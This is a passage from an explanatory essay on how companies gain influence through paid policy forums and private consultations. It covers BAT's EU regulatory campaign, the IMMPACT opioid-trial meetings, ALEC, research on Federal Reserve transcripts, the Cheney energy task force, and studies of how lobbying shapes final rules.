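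Smith and colleagues could not establish who wrote the text. BAT had several versions of the protocol in its files, which proves that the company saw drafts but not that it or the EPC supplied them. They also could not establish whether the British government had already meant to propose something similar. Crossick told them that the EPC had suggested a cost-benefit requirement to several governments and that most had welcomed it. But Britain was already assessing the cost of its own rules to business, and UNICE had supported cost-benefit analysis in 1995, before the Forum existed. The evidence is at least as consistent with a campaign that helped governments do what they already wanted as with one that changed their minds.

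#### The 1998 conference and the impact assessment rules

Because the protocol was vague, its effect would depend on how officials read it. In April 1998, while Britain held the EU presidency, the campaign staged a conference called "Managing Risk: A Balancing Act". BAT paid for it and helped choose the speakers and delegates. One keynote speaker, Steve Milloy, ran a group linked to Philip Morris's campaign against the science on secondhand smoke. The British presidency officially sanctioned the event, and the formal materials made little or no mention of BAT, so to a delegate it would have looked like a government event about good policymaking. David Clark, the minister who agreed to sanction it, had been a political adviser to BAT in 1992, but Smith and colleagues could not tell whether he knew BAT was behind the conference.

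In 2001 the Commission ran a pilot study of business impact assessment and commissioned the EPC to write a paper for it. Christopher Proctor, BAT's head of science and regulation, chaired the steering group of the Risk Forum, which had a large part in the paper. The paper acknowledged his role and argued that the Commission consulted too little. The pilot study's final report recommended minimum standards for consultation, which took effect in January 2003. The Commission had begun to introduce impact assessments for its proposals in 2002.

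These assessments differ from what BAT had asked for in that they cover social and environmental effects as well as economic ones, and officials need not convert everything into money. In practice, economic effects have had the most attention. One review of the 137 assessments the Commission carried out in 2005 and 2006 found that more than half did not contain the word "health".

It is hard to say how much of this BAT caused. Two Commission officials traced Better Regulation to the EPC, and Crossick traced the EPC's interest to Chalfen. In 2010 Smith and colleagues concluded that BAT and its allies had "fundamentally altered" EU policymaking. In their 2015 article they were more cautious, writing that business and governments may simply have wanted the same thing, and that it was too early to know whether the companies had benefited as they hoped. The later view seems better supported, because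 the EU had required a basic form of business impact assessment since 1986, and other scholars attribute the reforms to member states' worries about the quantity and quality of EU rules.

The procedures have still been useful to companies. By 2010, tobacco firms had used them to contest several laws, winning delays but no outright victories. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015) reports that the firms expected the later version of the agenda, "Smart Regulation", to increase their influence over the EU's new directive. The EU nevertheless adopted the directive.

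Chemical companies did better with REACH, the EU's main chemical safety law. They paid consultants for impact assessments that greatly exaggerated its costs. One consultancy, Arthur D. Little, was assessing the law for the German chemical industry when the Commission hired it to assess it too. It used the same methods for both, and its estimate of the cost to industry was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative one. The final law dropped a requirement to replace the most hazardous chemicals, and Smith and colleagues argue that the industry's assessments played a crucial part in that.

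After the story broke in 2010, the EPC's chief executive, Hans Martens, replied that BAT was "not very active" in the EPC and got no special favours, according to *European Policy Centre*, a page on the tobacco industry monitoring website Tobacco Tactics. That may have been true in 2010, but it does not fit the 1990s, when a summary by BAT's staff described the EPC as "a public affairs consultant".

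### IMMPACT and the testing of painkillers

The second forum had less to hide, because its subject was technical and its conclusions appeared in medical journals. In 2002 two medical professors, Dennis Turk of the University of Washington and Robert Dworkin of the University of Rochester, started a series of meetings on how to test painkillers, called the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials (IMMPACT). Its main purpose was to publish consensus statements on trial design.

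The private meetings, mostly in hotels around Washington, brought together 30 to 40 people, including academics, officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, and often as many as 14 company representatives. Only the companies paid, up to $25,000 a meeting according to The Washington Post's *Big drug firms paid for access to FDA painkiller meetings, e-mails say* (2013). The Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, which investigated the meetings with the medical news site MedPage Today, put the fee at up to $35,000 a year. FDA officials who regulated painkillers sat on the steering committee and wrote papers with company employees.

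This became public because an Ohio lawyer, Craig Mayton, used a public records request to get the organisers' emails from the University of Washington. The fullest account is the Post's longer report, which the blog Drug Shortage Report (2013) reposted. When a representative of Eli Lilly objected to the price in 2003, Dworkin told Turk that "20k is small change" for a company that wanted to take part. He listed what the companies got for it: "impact on FDA thinking, exposure to FDA thinking, exposure to academic opinion leaders", and authorship of journal articles. Organisers rarely itemise a forum's benefits so frankly, though Dworkin was defending his price and had reason to talk them up.

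When another company representative learned that ten companies had signed up at $25,000 each, he asked testily whether it really cost $250,000 to hold a meeting in Washington. Dworkin later told the Post that a meeting could cost up to $150,000 and that he never knew in advance how many sponsors would come. He and Turk each received up to $50,000 per meeting, which went into their academic research accounts.

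A staff member at the National Institutes of Health warned the organisers that people might see the meetings as a "pay to play process", and suggested holding them on the institutes' own campus and opening them to anyone interested. Dworkin answered, "It is difficult to imagine how an open meeting would develop consensus recommendations." The organisers did post the presentations on IMMPACT's website.

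#### The effect on trial design

Critics, including the psychiatrist Andrew Kolodny in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis* (2020), say the meetings led the FDA to accept a kind of trial that makes opioids look better than they are. In an ordinary trial, researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo and compare the results. In an "enriched enrolment randomised withdrawal" trial, everyone first takes the opioid for four to six weeks, and patients who cannot tolerate it or get no relief drop out. The researchers then randomly assign half of the remaining patients to stay on the drug and half to switch to a placebo.

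Suppose 1,000 people start such a trial and 400 of them drop out in the first weeks. The comparison then covers only the 600 who did well, and a doctor who reads the result cannot know in advance which sort of patient they are treating. Kolodny also points out that the 600 are by now physically dependent on the drug. Those who switch to a placebo may go into withdrawal, which heightens pain and so makes the opioid look better. Patients can also tell from withdrawal symptoms which group they are in, so the trial is no longer blind.

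The design has a respectable purpose. An ordinary trial averages results across patients, so it can miss the benefit of a drug that works well for a minority of them. Drug companies had long complained that this happened to painkillers, and the organisers of IMMPACT wanted to prevent such "false negatives".

Kolodny dates the FDA's reliance on the design for opioids to 2006, four years after the meetings began, and attributes the decision to talks between officials and executives there. He is an interested party because, as he discloses, he is an expert witness for states and counties suing opioid companies. The FDA approved 39 applications to sell opioids for chronic pain between 1997 and 2018, and 17 of them used the design, according to a study reported by MDedge, a medical news service.

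The best evidence of influence is a 2007 presentation entitled "The Impact of IMMPACT", in which Bob Rappaport, the head of the FDA's painkiller division, credited the group with affecting the agency's thinking. But academics and officials also spoke at the meetings, so this shows that the forum had influence, but not that its paying members did. Enriched enrolment also had support elsewhere in the FDA. WORLD's *Pills and bills* reported that when the agency issued draft guidance on the approach in December 2012, its deputy director for clinical science called it "potentially powerful". Nobody can say with confidence what the FDA would have done if IMMPACT had never met.

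#### The FDA's answer, and what followed

The FDA said that it knew of no improprieties and that its officials had not benefited financially. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said the agency's transparency and funding rules for partnerships with industry did not apply because IMMPACT was a private group. This was an odd defence, since it meant that officials could avoid the rules by attending a private group's meetings. A spokesman added, in a statement carried by CBS News' *Reports*, that recent discussions had dealt with trial design and not with any particular product. But a change in trial design affects every product that a company tests, so the distinction matters less than it seems to.

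Within days, Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a state with very high rates of opioid addiction, called for a full investigation. In February 2014 he and Senator David Vitter wrote to the University of Rochester asking for lists of attendees and payments. Gaffney (2014) reported in *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details* that Manchin was still waiting for a complete reply from the FDA.

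IMMPACT continued as part of ACTTION, a public-private partnership it had joined in 2011 and in which the FDA is a formal partner. *The ACTTION Guide to Clinical Trials of Pain Treatments, part II* describes IMMPACT as one of the partnership's major components. Companies still help fund it. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a recent IMMPACT statement by Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Bair and colleagues, discloses unrestricted grants from drug and device makers and warns readers not to infer that the FDA endorses it. The funding is easier to see now than it was in 2003, but the arrangement is otherwise much the same.

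### Access and the agenda

Opportunities to meet regulators are common. FDA staff speak at many industry conferences that charge for entry, as Gaffney (2013) pointed out in *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?*. Registration for one such conference that year cost between $995 and $2,595. The IMMPACT fee was about ten times the higher figure. The extra money presumably bought small meetings, repeated contact with the same officials, and a joint task. A regulator who has spent several years writing papers with a company's scientists knows their arguments very well.

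Companies had other ways to be heard, though. In 2002 the FDA asked an official committee of ten outside experts whether opioid labels should stop allowing promotion for common kinds of chronic pain. The committee, which had no entry fee, advised against the change. Kolodny reports that eight of its ten members had financial ties to drug companies. Because the industry had these other routes to the agency, it is hard to attribute the outcome to one set of paid seats.

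Influence over the agenda is easier to trace to the forums. IMMPACT's organisers set out to find benefits that standard trials missed. A forum that patients' families had paid for might have begun with the harms those trials missed, such as addiction, which Kolodny says companies still do not have to measure when an opioid trial ends. Nobody had to suppress the question of harms, because the scientists could discuss missed benefits in good faith and publish sound work on them. The companies had more control in the Risk Forum, where BAT had chosen the subject before it chose the think tank.

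The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds the annual meeting in Davos, works on a much larger scale. Large companies finance it through membership and partnership fees. Christina Garsten and Adrienne Sörbom's *Discreet Power* (2018) is an ethnography of the forum based on fieldwork and interviews. They stress that the forum has no mandate to carry out its ideas. It brings companies and politicians together around problems that it has helped to define, then depends on them to adopt its ideas. Garsten and Sörbom think this makes the organisation more fragile than its reputation suggests, but they also see a challenge to democracy, because unelected hosts and their paying members help to decide which problems count as urgent. Fieldwork can show how that happens, but not what governments would have done without Davos.

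### A say in the text

Companies play a much more direct part in lawmaking in the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation founded in 1973. Companies and state legislators draft "model bills" together on its task forces, for the legislators to introduce in their home states. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) puts ALEC's membership at about 2,000 legislators, roughly a third of all state legislators, and several hundred companies. Legislators pay $50 a year, while companies pay between $7,000 and $25,000 and can spend up to $50,000 more on sponsoring events.

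ALEC maintains that legislators have the final say over which model bills it adopts. But a bill must pass a preliminary vote in a task force before it reaches the board, and the New York Times found in meeting minutes that corporate members had sometimes blocked drafts that most of the legislators wanted. ALEC's policy director acknowledged that outside sources, companies and lawyers write most of the bills. By ALEC's count, state legislators introduced 826 bills based on its models in 2009 and passed 115, or 14%. In a separate newsletter for members, ALEC called itself a good investment for companies and said that "nowhere else can you get a return that high".

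Hertel-Fernandez combined leaked ALEC records from 1995 with a survey of state legislators from the same year to test where ALEC's bills succeed. States were more likely to pass the bills when conservatives governed and when legislators regarded business as their constituency, as one would expect if ALEC simply attracts people who already agree with it. But the bills also did better where legislators had fewer resources and spent less of their time on legislation. Within the legislatures, junior members outside the leadership were more likely to sponsor them.

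The second finding is harder to explain by agreement alone, and suggests that a conservative with no staff introduces ALEC's bill partly because it is already written. The evidence is a comparison between states at one moment, so other differences between well-staffed and poorly staffed legislatures could explain some of the pattern. Still, it offers a plausible reason to pay for a ready-made text, and it implies that the same seat is worth more when officials know less or have less time. Concern for reputation limits that value somewhat. Google and Facebook both announced in 2014 that they would stop working with ALEC, as Hertel-Fernandez noted in a summary of his research for the London School of Economics.

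None of the other forums gives its paying members such direct control. At CEPS, the think tank's researchers do the writing. IMMPACT's company scientists wrote jointly with academics and officials, and they produced only advice. The Risk Forum comes closest if BAT's drafts of the protocol reached the British delegation, but the documents don't show whether they did.

### The appearance of consensus

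In the 1990s officials were increasingly leaving tobacco companies out of policy discussions, and Smith and colleagues suggest that BAT pressed for compulsory consultation partly to get back in. The industry had also lost much of its credibility, which access alone would not restore. Early in the campaign, the companies agreed that they needed "a large reservoir of informed and favourable opinion" across the EU, which they could call on at short notice. An official who followed the subject might then have heard from the EPC, the employers' federations, a conference under the British presidency and, from 1999, the Fair Regulation Campaign, which BAT helped to finance. These would have looked like separate sources of support. Many of the supporters were sincere, and some would have backed the reforms anyway, but Smith and colleagues conclude that officials probably got a misleading impression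 of how deep the agreement was.

The disguise worked well. David Byrne, the European commissioner for health from 1999 to 2004, told the researchers that he would be "absolutely astonished" to learn that the EPC had been advocating for the tobacco industry. The seat in the forum helped BAT more than making the same arguments under its own name would have, because officials discount what a cigarette company says about health. BAT's new allies made it look more respectable but gained little respectability from it. Companies with better reputations have less to gain in this way.

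Companies openly attended IMMPACT's meetings, which produced consensus recommendations. Dworkin was probably right that forty invited people can agree on technical recommendations more easily than a public meeting can. He also told the Post that he knew of no published criticism of the group's guidelines. But such a consensus depends on who is invited, and readers of the final statement cannot tell how the discussion would have gone with more sceptics present.

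A later public meeting was something like a test of this question. In April 2023 the FDA asked its official advisory committee on painkillers to discuss the strengths and limits of the enriched-enrolment design for a new study of long-term opioid use. In a letter to the agency that September, Senators Manchin and Edward Markey reported widespread agreement that the design favoured a positive result from the start, that its findings would not apply to ordinary practice and that it could harm the patients who took part (U.S. Senate, 2023). The senators were campaigning against the design, so they had no reason to dwell on any dissent. It is also easier for a committee to agree on what is wrong with a trial than to design a better one.

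## What changes when policy is discussed behind closed doors?

Many paid forums keep their discussions private. CEPS uses the Chatham House Rule, and the organisers of IMMPACT doubted that an open meeting could reach a consensus. Organisers argue that people speak more frankly, and change their minds more easily, when nobody outside can quote them. James Madison made a similar argument about the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, which met in secret.

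Privacy could instead let people press for things they could not defend in public. An executive who would never tell a newspaper that a safety test costs too much may say so to an official over lunch, and the people who would bear the risk are not there to reply.

Both predictions could hold for the same meeting. Economists have tested the first with unusually good data from the US central bank. Evidence on the second is thinner and comes mainly from one scholar's comparison of lobbyists in public and in private, and from a long dispute over American energy policy.

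### When openness makes advice worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an expert's audience can be better off not seeing what the expert recommends, because an expert who wants to look clever may recommend whatever people expect a clever expert to recommend. Seeing how the decision turned out does help the audience.

One of his numerical examples can be applied to a committee that supervises banks. A bank is equally likely to be failing or sound, and the committee member judging it is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Nobody, including the member, knows whether the member is skilled. A skilled member always recognises a failing bank but recognises a sound one only half the time. An unskilled member is right half the time for either kind of bank. If the member always reports an honest impression, the advice is right five times out of eight.

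Now suppose the member cares only about looking skilled, and outsiders can see both the advice and what later happens to the bank. The table shows the probability outsiders would give to the member being skilled if they assumed that members were honest.

| Member's advice | Bank turns out to be failing | Bank turns out to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| "It is failing" | 67% | 50% |
| "It is sound" | 0% | 50% |

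A member who believes the bank is sound will be right two times out of three. But saying so gives them an average reputation of 33%, while saying it is failing gives them 56%. The member therefore says the bank is failing whatever they believe. Outsiders learn nothing about the member's skill, and the advice is right only half the time.

If outsiders can see only whether the decision turned out well, they will put the chance that a member is skilled at 60% after a success and 40% after a failure. Members then look most skilled by being right, so the member who thinks the bank is sound says so.

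This depends on one kind of judgement being much better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled members also recognised sound banks at least three times out of four, they would stay honest in public, and openness would be better because it would show outsiders who was competent. Members are also more tempted to conform when results are slow to appear, since only the fear of being proved wrong restrains them. Prat takes this as a reason to delay publication. In Sweden, for instance, citizens have no right to see the papers behind a public decision until officials have carried it out.

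### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates through the Federal Open Market Committee. Seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks join the discussion, but only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

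Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publishing transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the decision to publish came as a surprise, researchers could test his prediction by comparing transcripts of the same people talking before and after they knew that others would read them.

#### Less disagreement with the chairman

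*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal. This held when Meade and Stasavage controlled for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

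Two further checks suggested that publicity was a plausible cause. The Fed had always published the votes, so the new policy should not have affected them, and it did not. Members also became less willing to object in discussion and then vote in favour, as expected if they knew readers would now notice the inconsistency.

Even so, spoken disagreement was never very common. In an earlier count covering the same years, Meade (2005) found that voting members objected to the proposed rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%. Comparing periods can also pick up unrelated changes. For example, the economy was different after 1993, and President Clinton was appointing more academic economists as governors.

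#### Better preparation, less debate

To get round this problem, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers are still building their reputations, so publicity should affect them more, and the comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for the whole committee at once. The main analysis followed the 19 members in office in October 1993 for up to four years before and after that date.

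Hansen and colleagues analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. Members spend weeks preparing for the review of the economy, but in the policy debate that follows, they react to the chairman's proposal on the spot. A program sorted the words from both parts into 40 topics. The table shows how newcomers changed after 1993 relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed.

| Measure | All members, economic review | All members, policy debate | Newcomers relative to veterans, economic review | Newcomers relative to veterans, policy debate |
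|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements made | no clear change | −16% | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −29% | no clear change | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

Speeches in the policy debate became fewer and longer. Editing may account for some of the drop in statements, because after 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed short interjections. Editing is less likely to explain why newcomers changed more than veterans.

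Hansen and colleagues see two effects of publicity, discipline and conformity. Discipline means that members prepare more, and newcomers brought more figures to the economic review and covered more topics. Conformity appeared in the policy debate, where newcomers withdrew from the argument, kept to fewer topics and used language more typical of people who agreed with Greenspan.

The evidence for each effect has a weakness. The shift towards language of agreement was only 3.5%, and it was no longer statistically significant when the program used 70 topics. When the researchers applied their newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's own record of dissent, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The evidence for the drop in newcomers' statements and questions is stronger.

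Hansen and colleagues checked their evidence for discipline by pretending that the change had come in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic review appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost the same as the 48% in the table for the real change. The estimate was too imprecise to count as a finding, and they treat it as noise. They may be right, but the result makes the 48% less impressive. Newcomers' use of the two topics most concerned with data is better evidence, because it rose by 24% after the real change and fell in the check.

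To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence roughly as a search engine ranks web pages. Members scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up their topics. After 1993 the newcomers' influence grew, including their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, but add that this does not prove that monetary policy improved. Taking up a colleague's topic is only a rough sign of learning from them.

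#### Where the frank discussion goes

Publishing what people say in a meeting may move the discussion elsewhere. In the 1990s, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These private talks probably do not explain the effects of publication on newcomers, because the effects were stronger among the regional presidents, who had no such visits. But the talks show how easily the real discussion can take place off the record.

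The Fed is still debating this. Its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, said in an interview carried by the Miami Herald that the tape recorder "still looms large" and that good deliberation needs "a family fight". According to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*, he has asked a task force to review the committee's minutes and transcripts, among other things, and expects its advice by the end of 2026. The transcripts have not stopped members from voting against him. Kitco's *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026) reports that no Fed leader since the 1970s has met so much opposition so early. But formal votes are considered positions, so they don't show whether transcripts discourage members from voicing half-formed ideas, which was Greenspan's worry.

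The Bank of England's rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. The Bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, eight years later. Hansen and colleagues favor this compromise because it encourages members to prepare but keeps their first thoughts off the record.

### A laboratory test

Nobody knows what the right interest rate was at each Fed meeting, so the transcripts cannot show whether openness led to worse decisions. For *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Fehrler and Hughes ran an experiment where the right answer was known. They put 132 students in Zurich into groups of three, each with two "voters" and an "observer". The voters had to decide whether a hidden jar was blue or red. Blue was the status quo, and the group chose red only if both voted for it.

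In each round, each voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed, which meant seeing a ball that always matched the jar. The other voters saw a ball that matched the jar only 55% of the time. The two voters told each other what they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. The observer estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed, and the voters' pay depended entirely on that estimate.

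| What the observer could see | Wrong decisions, all rounds | When blue was right | When red was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 27.0% | 28.3% | 25.8% |
| The decision and each vote | 30.8% | 15.5% | 46.1% |
| The decision, each vote and the discussion | 33.3% | 15.8% | 50.7% |

In private, voters nearly always told each other whether they were well informed, and nearly always told the truth. When the observer could read the chat, only half said how well informed they were. Most of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. Voters who had seen a weak clue often stuck to it, even when their partner had a better one, because switching would have revealed that their clue was weak.

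When the observer could see the votes but not the discussion, well-informed voters lied to their partners about what they had seen in 19% of cases, although in theory all voters should have shared everything. Each voter now got individual credit for a correct vote, so a partner's mistake did not hurt a well-informed voter and could make them look better by comparison.

The title overstates the result a little. Openness produced more mistakes overall but fewer when the status quo was right, because voters who stick to their own clues rarely reach the unanimity needed for change. If a wrong change does much more harm than a missed one, the open committee is the better choice. The students also had a stake only in their reputation, not in the decision, so the experiment is a clean test of Prat's kind of argument but a poor model of a company that wants a particular rule.

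### How lobbyists argue in private

In *Backstage behaviour*, Naurin (2007) studied business lobbyists, who want particular rules, and compared their behaviour in more and less transparent settings in Sweden and the EU to test two theories. Deliberative democratic theory predicts that publicity civilises people, because they must give reasons that others can accept instead of bargaining for their own interests. Negotiation theory predicts that publicity makes problems harder to solve and pushes the sides further apart.

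Naurin's results favoured negotiation theory. In a book on the same subject, he drew on interviews with lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and on previously confidential lobbying letters, and concluded that the good effects of publicity seem overrated. But he also needed deliberative theory to explain lobbyists' behaviour, because they don't simply drop arguments about the public interest in private.

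This makes sense because an official who wants to help a company still has to justify the decision to colleagues and ministers, and saying that it would raise the company's profits doesn't help. British American Tobacco's appeal to better lawmaking is an example of an argument that an official can use.

Naurin's findings weaken the crudest worry about closed doors, that lobbyists speak of the public good outside and demand favours inside. But a company can still make a respectable argument in private, based on figures that nobody with other interests has a chance to check.

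### The Cheney energy task force

In January 2001 President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a group of cabinet members and other officials in drafting a national energy policy. Their report, released that May, made more than 100 recommendations, including oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska and more nuclear power. The White House refused to say whom the group had consulted.

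It took six years for a fairly full account of whom the task force had consulted to emerge. Congress's audit office reported in 2003 that the task force had taken advice mainly from oil, coal, nuclear, gas and electricity companies and their lobbyists. In 2007 The Washington Post obtained a list of about 300 groups and individuals who had met the task force's staff. An Exxon Mobil vice president was among the first, in February, and Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron, had two meetings. Thirteen environmental groups came on a single day in early April, when the staff had already largely finished a first draft.

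The best evidence of an industry's words reaching policy is a March 2001 email in which a lobbyist at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, sent the Energy Department a draft presidential order. The draft required agencies to assess how new regulations would affect energy supplies. The White House energy task force recommended such an order, and in May President Bush signed one that closely resembled the draft.

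This email is clearer evidence than anything researchers found in the tobacco case, but even it does not show that the lobbyist changed anyone's mind. Bush and Cheney had both worked in the oil industry and campaigned for more domestic production, so they may have welcomed a text that did what they already wanted. The audit office said it could not tell how much outside advice had shaped the report, because the White House had given it too little information.

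#### The fight over the records

The audit office sued Cheney for the names, but a judge ruled in December 2002 that it had no standing, and it did not appeal. Two campaign groups, Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, relied instead on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many outside advisory groups to work in public. The law exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, as Cheney's formally was. The campaigners argued that lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members.

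A trial judge let the campaigners ask for documents to prove that outsiders had been members of the group. In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, telling it to give more weight to the burden on the presidency. The appeals court ended the case in 2005, ruling that outsiders count as members only if they can vote on or veto the group's decisions.

That test is so narrow that a lobbyist could attend every meeting and write half the report without satisfying it. Most participants in a paid forum could do the same, because the hosts usually keep the final say. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act were more successful, because that law covers government departments. They produced thousands of pages from the Energy Department, including the oil lobbyist's email.

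The legal case for secrecy rests on the same idea as Greenspan's. In the 1974 Watergate case, the Supreme Court said that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", which Prat cites in support of his argument. But the court was defending the confidentiality of a president's advisers, whose job is to serve the president. An oil company's lobbyist serves the company, so it is less obvious why the public should protect the lobbyist's candour.

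### From central banks to policy forums

Members of the Fed's committee share a legal duty and are judged on their expertise, so the main danger of publicity is that they will be afraid of looking foolish. A company's representative in a policy forum is there to serve the company, and publicity may make that person stick to the official line, as negotiation theory predicts. The Fed studies therefore apply better to the officials and academics in a forum than to the company representatives.

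The comparison with the Fed is imperfect even for academics. Members at the Fed worried about an audience outside the room, whereas a researcher in a paid forum who hopes for a grant may be sitting next to the person who could give it. The Chatham House Rule hides the researcher's remarks from journalists but not from the funder. Closed doors may therefore give the least protection to the people whose frankness about a company would be most useful. No study seems to have measured this.

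The Fed was also much less secretive before 1993 than many forums are now. It named its members, published their votes and issued a summary of each discussion that did not attribute views to individuals. The studies compare that arrangement with publishing full transcripts. They give some support for leaving names out of the notes, but none for hiding the list of participants, companies' written submissions or their comments on a draft. Companies prepare their submissions and comments in advance, so publishing them should encourage discipline more than conformity. Other experts could also check a company's cost estimates before officials relied on them.

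The length of the delay matters too. The Fed's five-year delay suits a committee that makes a new decision every few weeks. But a regulation can stay in force for decades, and critics benefit most from seeing a company's request to weaken it while they can still do something about it. By Prat's reasoning, a policy forum should publish its records when people can begin to judge the results, which would be soon after officials put the rule into effect.

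## Do consultations change the final rules?

What a company says in a forum, openly or privately, affects the public only if it leads officials to change a rule. The most thorough research on whether this happens covers US federal agencies, which publish each proposed rule, the comments on it and the final rule. Anyone may comment for free, so this research does not test paid forums directly, but it does show how often organised interests get what they ask for, and in which circumstances.

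### Tracing a request into a rule

Researchers compare the draft with the final text, classify what each participant asked for, and score how closely the changes match the requests. Suppose an agency proposes that "a hospital must report a serious device failure within 5 days". Three groups comment on the clause, and the final rule reads "a hospital must report a serious device failure within 15 days of confirming it".

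| Commenter | Request | Did the rule move its way? | Share of the request granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | 30 days | Yes | 10 of the 25 extra days (40%) |
| Hospital association | 15 days, counted from confirmation | Yes | All |
| Patient group | 2 days | No | None |

With scores for hundreds of clauses, a researcher can test whether businesses are more successful than other commenters at changing the text. The method works on any text with published drafts, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

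The hospital association's perfect score does not prove that it caused the change. The agency's lawyers may have noticed that another law already allows 15 days. Officials may have proposed 5 days while planning to settle for 15. Or the association may have heard that the change was coming and then asked for it. The method can also miss influence. If the device maker had persuaded officials, before they published anything, to drop a duty to recall faulty devices, the duty would not appear in any draft and the comparison would not detect its removal.

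Software speeds up the comparison but can mistake a substantive change for a minor edit. The two versions of the clause share most of their words, although the deadline has tripled. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tested this on rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They took 116 obligations (single duties such as a deadline or a reporting requirement) that had changed and had each drawn at least five comments. A text-similarity program classed 58 of them as merely edited. Fan and Yao then read the clauses without seeing the program's results and judged whether a regulated company would have to act differently. They counted only 15 as mere edits.

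### Comments and White House lobbying

The best-known study of comments is *A Bias Towards Business?*, in which Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and they had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. The second result may partly reflect the kind of rule involved, since an agency can please companies without annoying anyone else when only companies care enough about a rule to comment.

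Companies can also lobby after the comment period has closed. An agency must send the near-final text of any significant rule to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, which can ask for changes. Outside groups can request a meeting there. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found that groups had lobbied OMB on only 126 of the 1,526 final rules it reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text of the lobbied rules before and after review, and found that the median rule changed by 11%. The table shows how much more of the text changed with each additional group, firm or meeting.

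| One more... | Extra change in the text (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| interest group lobbying OMB | 0.6 | Yes |
| professional lobbying firm | 1.9 | Yes |
| meeting with only industry groups present | 2.3 | Yes |
| meeting with only public interest groups present | 5.0 | No |

Haeder and Yackee conclude that industry lobbying is associated with change when nobody opposes it, and that unopposed public interest groups do not seem to have the same influence. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is shakier, because the estimate for public interest groups is larger than the one for industry but far less precise. They later noted in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) that public interest groups had lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. The data show that industry often lobbied unopposed, but can't show how OMB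 would treat public interest groups in the same position.

The software also measured only how much a rule changed, not whether it became weaker or stricter. Haeder and Yackee read the changes, weighted them by importance and got much the same results, but they give only two examples of the direction of change. In the first, drug industry groups lobbied on a rule that would remove certain inhalers from the market, and one asked for more time for a common asthma drug. The final rule gave that drug an extra year. The second example shows that a well-organised group other than a business can also get a hearing. A union of administrative law judges, the officials who hear disputes over social security benefits, visited the government to lobby on a rule. The government then dropped a minimum number of cases that each judge had to process in a year.

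The timing of this review helps narrow down the cause, because by then the agency has answered the public comments and the president's staff have usually had earlier chances to object. But a rule that troubles the White House may both change a lot and attract lobbyists, and Haeder and Yackee say the association may or may not be causal.

### Meetings before the Volcker Rule

Officials settle much of a rule before they propose it. US courts have encouraged this by striking down final rules that stray too far from the proposal, so agencies try to propose a nearly finished rule. Records of this early stage are rare, but regulators published logs of their meetings on the Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The rule restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress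 left many of the definitions to the regulators.

Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, counted the meetings logged by five agencies between the signing of the act in July 2010 and the proposed Volcker Rule in October 2011. Financial institutions had 351 meetings, their law firms had 35, and their trade associations and lobbyists had 32. Together, these made up 93% of the total, and JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. Unions, public interest groups and researchers had 19. The other 12 were with the two senators who had sponsored the rule, the former central banker Paul Volcker, or their staff.

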